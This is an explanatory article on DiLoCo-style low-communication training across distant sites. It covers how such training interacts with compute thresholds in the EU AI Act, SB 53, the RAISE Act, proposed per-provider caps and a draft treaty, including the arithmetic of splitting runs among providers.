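# Low-communication distributed training and per-provider limits on AI training compute

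## What a training run is and why it has usually stayed in one place

An AI model learns from data during training. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and many of the developers that train them rent the chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Governments can use the amount of computation that goes into a model, called its training compute, to predict roughly how capable the model will be. Several laws and proposals therefore impose duties once a training run's compute passes a set amount.

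Some rules put the duty on the cloud provider. A per-provider cap requires a provider to report or stop when the compute it supplies to one customer or one run reaches a limit. Because the cap applies to each provider separately, a developer might be able to avoid it by dividing a run among several providers so that none reaches the limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying a workload to avoid regulation. Whether dividing a run this way would work depends first on how much data its chips have to exchange, and how often.

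### Steps, gradients and FLOP

A large language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model predicts the next token from the text before it. A token is a short word or part of a word.

Training starts with random weights and corrects them over many steps. In each step, the chips run the model over a batch of text and compare its predictions with the actual text. They then work backward through the model to calculate in which direction and by how much to adjust each weight to reduce the error. These corrections, one for each weight, make up the gradient. The chips adjust the weights and move on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over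 the internet scale?* (2025) that this took about 235,000 steps.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying or adding two numbers. (Chip speeds come in FLOP per second.) A short formula estimates the total for a run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds another four. The estimate comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of six.

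Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. These are the figures for INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on chips spread across several continents. The European Commission's guidelines on its AI law use the same calculation. One worked example, which PPC Land reported in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

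The formula is only approximate. It ignores the part of the work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is small in most large models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, uses a constant between 5 and 8, depending on the model's design. Misreading N can cause a larger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, so N must count only the active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and over 30 trillion training tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Its training compute is therefore about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate seven times as large, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

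One can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they run and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that each chip runs at roughly half its rated speed. This method matters a good deal for oversight because a developer knows N and D, while a cloud provider knows only the number of chips and how long they ran.

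### Why the chips need fast links

The simplest way to use many chips for one training run is data parallelism. Each replica, a full copy of the model, starts from the same weights and runs a forward and backward pass over its own share of the batch to compute a gradient. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, so they are identical again when the next step starts. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that the forward pass needs no communication between replicas, so all the traffic comes in the backward pass.

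The amount of traffic depends on the size of the model, at one number per weight, and not on how much text the replica has just processed. Adding chips shortens the computing part of each step but not the exchange, so at some point the chips spend more time waiting than computing. According to the textbook, avoiding that point requires each chip to handle more tokens per step than the chip's speed divided by the bandwidth of its link. Google's TPU v5p chip performs 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and has links that carry 1.8 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, so it needs about 2,550 tokens per step, which is easy to arrange. For a home connection of 60 megabits per second, the same formula gives tens of millions of tokens per chip, which is on the scale of the entire batch that DeepSeek-V3's developers divided among all their chips. Bigger batches would help, but only up to the "critical batch size", beyond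 which extra data in a batch adds little to the learning.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism over typical home internet connections, which upload at about 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years for communication alone. Each synchronization sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter. That is 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, which takes about 8 days to transfer at that speed, and the run needs 235,000 synchronizations.

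The same arithmetic gives very different results for faster links. Epoch AI cites the speeds in the lower rows for a business internet connection and for data-center equipment.

| Link | Speed | One synchronization | 235,000 synchronizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits/s | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| Business internet line | 10 gigabits/s | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One data-center network port | 400 gigabits/s | 107 seconds | 10 months |
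| One server rack with 72 such ports | 28.8 terabits/s | 1.5 seconds | 4 days |

The table shows why developers have usually built everything in one place. If every step ends with a full exchange, a large model needs links that the ordinary internet cannot offer. Nobody would train a large model the way the top row assumes, though. Developers can send fewer bits per number or synchronize less often. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) synchronizes less often by letting replicas run hundreds of steps independently between exchanges.

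Communication demands are stricter still inside a cluster (a set of chips joined by fast links at one site). With common training settings, each parameter needs about ten bytes of memory, so a chip with 96 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 9 billion parameters. A larger model needs many chips for each replica. In one common arrangement, these chips exchange intermediate results within every layer of the model, and any delay holds up the next calculation. When a run spans distant sites, each site therefore usually runs its replica on a whole cluster with its own fast links.

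A rich company can also buy fast links over long distances, and Epoch AI concludes that dedicated fiber could support a training run across sites thousands of kilometers apart. It still expects companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get one. Long-distance links add points of failure, complicate scheduling and saving progress, and need construction permits from several jurisdictions. A single campus also gives a company more choice of training methods, because any method that works across distant sites also works in one place, but not the reverse. The main reason to use several sites is electricity, since utilities already struggle to supply several gigawatts at one location.

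### What regulators and cloud providers can see

This concentration helps regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) finds compute much easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm, but a chip is a physical object, and its owner can refuse access to it or disconnect a user. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML builds.

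The buildings are also easy to spot. Microsoft's data center in Iowa, of the type used to train GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of that class existed in 2023. In the Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that splitting runs across sites changes little, because only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model (one at or near the largest scale so far), even across several sites combined.

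Satellite images may miss data centers that are underground or inside other industrial sites, and they don't show what a known data center is running. Most data centers do a lot of work unrelated to AI. A regulator who wants to know about a particular training run therefore needs records from whoever operates the hardware, which is why the discussion came to include cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government set up a scheme for companies that sell AI compute to check their customers' identities, as banks do.

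*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what those companies could report, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. Providers know who pays the bill, although some of the identity data is easy to falsify. They also know which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, which is very hard for the customer to alter because the bill depends on it. They monitor electricity use and traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some also record how busy each chip is. They do not normally see the customer's code, training data or model settings, because their contracts and systems are designed to keep them out. So a provider cannot simply look up N and D and apply the formula.

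It can still multiply chips, speed and hours, and that gives a ceiling on what the customer could have computed. A ceiling is all it is, since the same chips over the same month might have trained one large model or several small ones, or answered queries to a finished model. To tell these apart the provider has to look at patterns. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training to show steady heavy use of the chips, regular traffic among them and little traffic to the outside internet. (That last sign assumes a run in one place. Replicas at different providers would have to exchange updates over an outside network.)

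Automated classifiers have done well at this sort of recognition under favorable conditions. On records from a computing cluster at MIT, one set distinguished AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this figure because in most such studies the researchers ran the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who deliberately disguise their work.

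Each provider's records cover only its own machines, a more basic limitation that better classifiers would not fix. If a developer rents equally from three companies, each company has accurate records for a third of the run, and only the developer knows the total.

### Three ways to spread a run

A multi-site run is one training run spread over distant clusters, whoever owns them. Other terms are used inconsistently. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy discussions conflate two kinds of training. They call training "distributed" when one organization coordinates physically distant pools of compute, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They call it "decentralised" when a community contributes the compute without a central coordinator, and their example is INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI, however, uses "decentralized" even for a network of giant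 data centers belonging to a single company.

The distinction is useful but too coarse for a per-provider cap, because "distributed" covers two cases that such a cap would treat very differently.

Sometimes a single company owns all the sites used in a training run. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. A limit on each cluster could miss a run like this, but a limit on all the compute the owner supplies would not, since the owner's records cover every site. However, the owner may also be the developer, which leaves no outside supplier to report the run. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that suppliers' duties should extend to compute that a company provides to itself.

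In the other case, one developer rents from several cloud providers. The developer still controls the whole run and knows exactly how much compute it has used, but none of the providers does. A per-provider cap is most vulnerable to this arrangement. As the table shows, the technical obstacle has been that plain data parallelism needs a very fast link between replicas in different companies' data centers.

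The remaining arrangement is a decentralized run in the narrow sense, in which many independent contributors pool their hardware over the public internet. The hardware can range from rented data-center chips to consumers' own graphics cards, and some of it may never appear in a cloud provider's records. Some projects also aim to have the machines coordinate directly with one another, so that the run has no central server and new participants can join without anyone's approval. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had fully achieved this as of 2025, so a regulator could still expect to find some organization coordinating the run.

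## What compute rules count

Whether a developer benefits from splitting a training run depends on which compute the rule counts. The main laws in force count all the compute that goes into one model, wherever the chips are. Governments and researchers have also proposed rules based on the speed of one cluster, or on the compute that one cloud provider supplies to one customer. If a developer splits a run equally among five providers, a per-model rule still applies to the full amount, while a per-provider cap applies to a fifth of it.

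### The whole model

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities" and poses "systemic risk". Its developer then has to evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", which has nothing to do with cloud providers.)

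The threshold applies to cumulative compute. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model used to teach a smaller one don't count.

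Under one of the instructions, when a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the total. This fits multi-site training almost exactly. In a DiLoCo run, the developer averages the replicas' changes, so every replica's compute counts, however rarely the replicas synchronize.

A developer that rents from several clouds can estimate the compute used at each one from chip-hours and add up the results. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵.

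A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies have to reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts, and to keep track afterward if the estimate is below the threshold. A developer planning to use five clouds may therefore have to notify the Commission before any of them has supplied compute. If a consortium commissions a model from many contributors and releases it, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the developer, though it decides case by case.

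Compute can still be counted separately when unrelated companies train the same model in turn. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company continues with 2 × 10²⁴. Together they have used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the second company's compute is only 22% of the original, and the first isn't responsible for training it neither did nor ordered. On a literal reading, neither has to notify anyone. The gap is narrow because work that another company does on a developer's behalf counts as the developer's own, the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

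The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the rules that already applied began on August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

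California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. The definition does not depend on where the chips are or who owns them. These developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

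SB 53 requires a developer to include its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when calculating revenue, but the definition has no such requirement for compute. A group that split a training run among subsidiaries might argue that none of them had used 10²⁶ operations. The argument looks weak, since the law also covers whoever "initiated the training" and intended to use the full amount, but adding a sentence that pools affiliates' compute would remove the doubt.

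New York's RAISE Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

There is no federal counterpart. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it was in force only from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). As of November 4, 2026, Congress had enacted no general rules for private AI systems, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

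### The cluster

The same executive order also required companies to report any cluster of machines in a single data center if its top speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and its internal links exceeded 100 gigabits per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the same thresholds. The Commerce Department later proposed a reporting rule that kept the speed threshold but raised the link threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

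A threshold of this kind measures how fast a cluster could train a model, not how much training anyone does on it. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so the order's threshold corresponds to about 101,000 of them. At half its top speed, a cluster of that size would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days could do the same training on a single cluster of about 23,000 chips, well under the threshold. Dividing the run among several sites would make each cluster smaller still, and the order didn't require anyone to add up clusters in different places.

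Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a far stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that limits both training runs and clusters. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty starts. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to report such a run before it began and hand over its code, data and estimated total compute.

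The treaty would also require governments to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a declared facility. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected, and would be updated at least every 90 days. There is a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because a group of slower chips with a lot of memory could still hold a large model.

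Scher and colleagues chose this size to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. So a small unregistered cluster could do some training, but would take impractically long to reach the banned amount on its own.

Dividing a run among many such clusters is the obvious way around this, and the treaty's definition of a cluster is meant to prevent it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed, so two small clusters a thousand kilometers apart would count as one if they trained the same model, even over an ordinary internet connection. The treaty would also forbid governments from breaking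 up clusters or moving chips between sites to avoid registration.

Finding the chips is harder than defining them. Scher and colleagues expect that data centers with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate, and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Rahman argues that a developer could exploit this by training on many clusters that are each too small for the authorities to notice.

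### The customer of a cloud provider

Per-provider caps belong here. The provider reports, and it can add together only what it has supplied to that customer.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The requirement depended on the model the customer might train, but each provider would have had to judge that from its own dealings with the customer. A provider that supplied a fifth of the compute for a training run, without knowing about the rest, might have seen nothing to report.

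California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, according to the summary in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The requirement would have depended on how much compute a single customer used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which analysts at the California State Assembly call "much narrower than its predecessor", puts its duties on developers rather than cluster operators.

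*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a know-your-customer scheme, proposed by Egan and Heim, in which a provider would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. A low warning level would flag more divided training runs, but also more customers who are doing nothing the rule is meant to catch.

No per-provider cap on training compute appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026, so the loophole that a cap would create is so far a problem for people designing future rules.

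### One run at five clouds

Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, on H100s running at half their top speed. The developer needs about 23,400 chips and can rent them all from one provider in one data center, or rent 4,700 from each of five providers and combine the results. The table ignores any compute lost by splitting the run. The caps in the last two rows are hypothetical because no real one exists.

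| Rule | Who reports | Run in one place | Same run at five clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | Over: 10²⁶ | Over: 10²⁶ |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: model above 10²⁶ | Developer | Just over | Just over |
| 2023 US order: cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (revoked) | Company with the cluster | Under: 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Under: 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at each site |
| Scher and colleagues: cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (proposed) | Government | Over: 23,400 | Over: 4,700 at each site, 23,400 together |
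| Scher and colleagues: no run above 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed) | Government | Banned | Banned |
| Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per provider (invented) | Cloud provider | Just over | Under: 2 × 10²⁵ at each provider |
| Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per provider (invented) | Cloud provider | Over: 10²⁶ | Over: 2 × 10²⁵ at each provider |

Splitting the run changes the result only under the higher per-provider cap. Under the lower cap, all five providers would still have to report, because each supplies twice the limit. A run of C FLOP split equally among n providers stays below a cap of T only if C/n is less than T. To keep a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would need at least eleven providers. How practical that is depends on the efficiency lost with each extra site.

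### Detection and legal duty

In the five-cloud example, a developer that sells its model in Europe has to notify the Commission however it arranges the run. Splitting the run makes a cloud provider less likely to notice its size, but the developer still knows the total. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, it breaks the law, and splitting the run may make the violation harder to find.

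If a per-provider cap were the only rule, a developer could legally split its run across providers, unless the cap came with a ban on splitting like the one in the treaty draft. Where a law already puts the duty on the developer, a provider's report helps the authorities check what the developer tells them. This check is needed only if the developer is dishonest, and a dishonest developer can defeat it by using enough providers.

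According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute rules in Europe and the United States have relied on self-reported figures from developers, and no government has an independent technical way to verify those figures or find runs that developers leave out. This would be a bigger problem under any law that let a government delay or block the largest runs, because officials would need a reliable compute total while training was still under way.

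The size of the penalties also affects how much detection matters. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those state fines are small for a developer that can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the state laws depend more heavily on developers' concern for their reputation and on the chance of detection. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, considering, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered.

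## How DiLoCo trains one model at distant sites

A developer that rents chips from five clouds to train one model needs a method such as DiLoCo, because the links between clouds are usually too slow for plain data parallelism. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (2023), and most later low-communication methods build on it.

### One round of training

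A DiLoCo run repeats the same round many times:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, so there are M replicas of one model.
2. Each replica trains for H inner steps on its own share of the data, without any contact with the other sites.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it had at the start of the round. The differences, one per weight, make up its pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
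5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round. This is the outer step.
6. Every site loads the updated weights, and the next round begins.

The inner steps are ordinary training steps inside each site's own cluster. Only the exchange of pseudo-gradients uses the long-distance links.

Two equations describe the updates:

Inner step, H times per round at each site: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, gᵢ)

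Outer step, once per round: θ ← θ − η(Δ + μb)

In the inner step, θᵢ is the weights of replica i and gᵢ is the gradient from its latest batch. AdamW, the most widely used optimizer for language models, uses this gradient to update the weights. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size.

In the outer step, θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and Δ for the average of the M pseudo-gradients. The momentum, b, is a weighted running total of the averages from all rounds so far. Before each outer step, the optimizer replaces b with μb + Δ, so older rounds count for less, and μ determines how slowly their influence fades. The outer learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. This update is called Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues got the best results with η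 = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

Suppose two sites start the first round with a weight at 1.000 and finish with it at 0.990 and 0.986. Their pseudo-gradients for this weight are 0.010 and 0.014, which average 0.012. The momentum is also 0.012, since there are no earlier rounds. The outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.012 + 0.9 × 0.012), or about 0.016, so the new weight is 0.984. Plain averaging would have given 0.988. If later rounds keep moving the weight in the same direction, the momentum builds until each outer step is seven times the average change. If they move it back and forth, the changes mostly cancel.

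Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing them as well, which tripled the traffic but improved the model very little.

### From phones to language models

Researchers were already averaging the weights of separately trained copies of a model in 2010, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). The idea became popular through work on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes federated averaging, a method for training models on data that is too private or too large to upload. Each phone trains on its own data for a while, then a server averages the resulting weights. This method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronizing at every step.

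Stich (2018) worked out how rarely the copies can synchronize in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights at each step. In local SGD, several workers run SGD independently and average their weights at least once every H steps. When H = 1, this is the same as data parallelism. When H equals the total number of steps, the workers may average only once, at the end.

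Stich proved that local SGD can learn as fast per step as data parallelism, as long as H doesn't grow faster than the square root of the ratio of total steps to workers. Workers can therefore synchronize half as often if the run is four times as long, but must synchronize twice as often if there are four times as many of them. The proof works because workers that stay close together have similar gradients, and averaging removes much of the random noise in them. When H is too large, the workers drift apart and averaging helps less.

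The proof covers only convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the same lowest value. Neural networks aren't convex, and early results on large ones were discouraging. Douillard and colleagues cite a 2021 study of image classifiers, which concluded that local SGD "encounters challenges at scale". Most earlier work synchronized at least every 20 steps, which is too often for distant sites.

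DiLoCo also borrows from FedOpt, a 2021 refinement of federated averaging that treats the average change in weights as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that standard FedOpt resets the inner optimizer's state every round, while DiLoCo keeps it.

### Why the outer optimizer beats plain averaging

Plain averaging is the same as an outer step with η = 1 and no momentum. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured how this affects loss (average prediction error) on a model with 512 million parameters, eight replicas and H = 15. The loss was 2.760 with DiLoCo and 2.868 without outer momentum. Ordinary data parallelism reached 2.69, so removing the momentum made DiLoCo's gap with it about two and a half times as large.

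*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this with theory. Inner learning rates have to be fairly small, because large ones amplify noise and make the replicas drift apart. A larger outer learning rate, sometimes above 1, can make up for the small inner steps, but it can't make up for an inner learning rate that is too high. The paper also proves that Nesterov momentum in the outer step makes more progress per round of communication. Like Stich's, its proofs assume a convex problem and plain SGD inside each replica.

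Momentum also helps when there is only one replica, and so nothing to average. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) applied DiLoCo's outer step to single-replica training and matched AdamW's results with 1.5 to 2.5 times less compute, in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) gives theoretical evidence that this kind of two-level training improves optimization directly.

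Claims that DiLoCo matches data parallelism usually compare it with a run that uses AdamW alone, but a developer with a single site could add the outer step too. When Kallusky and colleagues varied the number of replicas, DiLoCo did best with only one. The usual comparison therefore understates what a developer gives up by splitting a run.

### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They usually used eight replicas and H = 500. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model first trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. Eight replicas then trained for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds.

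The table compares the result with other ways to continue training the same model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with a batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
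| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica with eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo performed better than data parallelism with the same compute while synchronizing 1/500 as often. It did worse than a single replica that took eight times as many steps, so it used its compute less efficiently than that slower run. Douillard and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

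The method was robust to several changes in the training setup. Starting from random weights instead of a partly trained model raised perplexity by only about 0.1. The replicas did about equally well whether they trained on random samples of the data or on different kinds of text. When each replica had a 50% chance of missing each synchronization, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Adding replicas helped only up to a point. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

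These were tiny models. By the 6ND formula, the main experiment took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one forty-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

Later work suggests that H = 500 can raise perplexity much more than the 2023 results implied. In those results, going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised it by only 2.9%. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, using eight replicas. Perplexity was 17.53 with data parallelism, while with DiLoCo it was 18.65 at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. One likely reason for the large gap is that the run had only about 19,000 steps, which leaves 38 outer steps at H = 500 and 19 at H = 1,000. A frontier run has many more steps and could probably tolerate a larger H. Rather than keep H fixed, *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts it and the outer optimizer's settings during training.

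### How much traffic remains

Suppose a developer uses DiLoCo to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with one replica at each site. Each site has enough chips to finish the run's 235,000 steps in 60 days of pure computing, or 22 seconds per step.

Each synchronization still moves one 32-bit number per parameter in each direction, or 5.4 terabytes in all. All the parameters count, including those in experts that process few of the tokens, because the sites have to agree on every weight. The average rate is

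R = 64N / (H × s)

where R is in bits per second, N is the number of parameters and s is the number of seconds per step. The table assumes a 10-gigabit business line at each site and that the chips wait during each exchange.

| | H = 1 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synchronizations | 235,000 | 2,350 | 470 |
| Data per synchronization | 5.4 TB | 5.4 TB | 5.4 TB |
| Total data per site | 1.3 million TB | 12,600 TB | 2,500 TB |
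| Average rate over the computing time | 1,950 Gbit/s | 19.5 Gbit/s | 3.9 Gbit/s |
| Computing between synchronizations | 22 seconds | 37 minutes | 3 hours |
| Time for each exchange | 72 minutes | 72 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Share of time spent computing | 0.5% | 34% | 72% |
| Length of the run | 32 years | 6 months | 83 days |

With H = 500, a link that any large business can buy adds 23 days to a 60-day run. A link ten times as fast would add about two days. A home connection would still be far too slow, since each exchange would take 8 days.

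A larger H doesn't make any single exchange smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that DiLoCo divides total traffic by H but leaves peak bandwidth unchanged. The link carries nothing for three hours, then must move 5.4 terabytes while expensive chips sit idle. To finish in one minute, a site would need a link of about 720 gigabits per second, whether it synchronizes every step or every 500 steps.

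### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, changed the method to remove these bursts. They made three changes.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes the fragments at different times. If there are two fragments and each synchronizes every 100 steps, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic is the same as when the whole model synchronizes at once, but each exchange is smaller. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so this reduced its peak traffic eightfold.

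Douillard and colleagues also let training continue during an exchange. A site sends its pseudo-gradient for one fragment and keeps taking inner steps. When the other sites' results arrive, it applies the outer step to the old weights and mixes the result with its current weights, for example half and half. The site does not have to wait, but the results it receives are slightly out of date. In tests with a model of 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

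Much longer delays can ruin a run. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) found that the standard outer settings (learning rate η = 0.7 and momentum μ = 0.9) did very badly when updates arrived late. Settings without momentum did much better, so momentum, which makes DiLoCo work well when updates are on time, can hurt it when they are late.

The remaining change was quantization, which means storing each number in fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo sends pseudo-gradients as 4-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough size. Each site converts them back to 32 bits before adding them up, so rounding errors don't accumulate. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality, even with models of a billion parameters.

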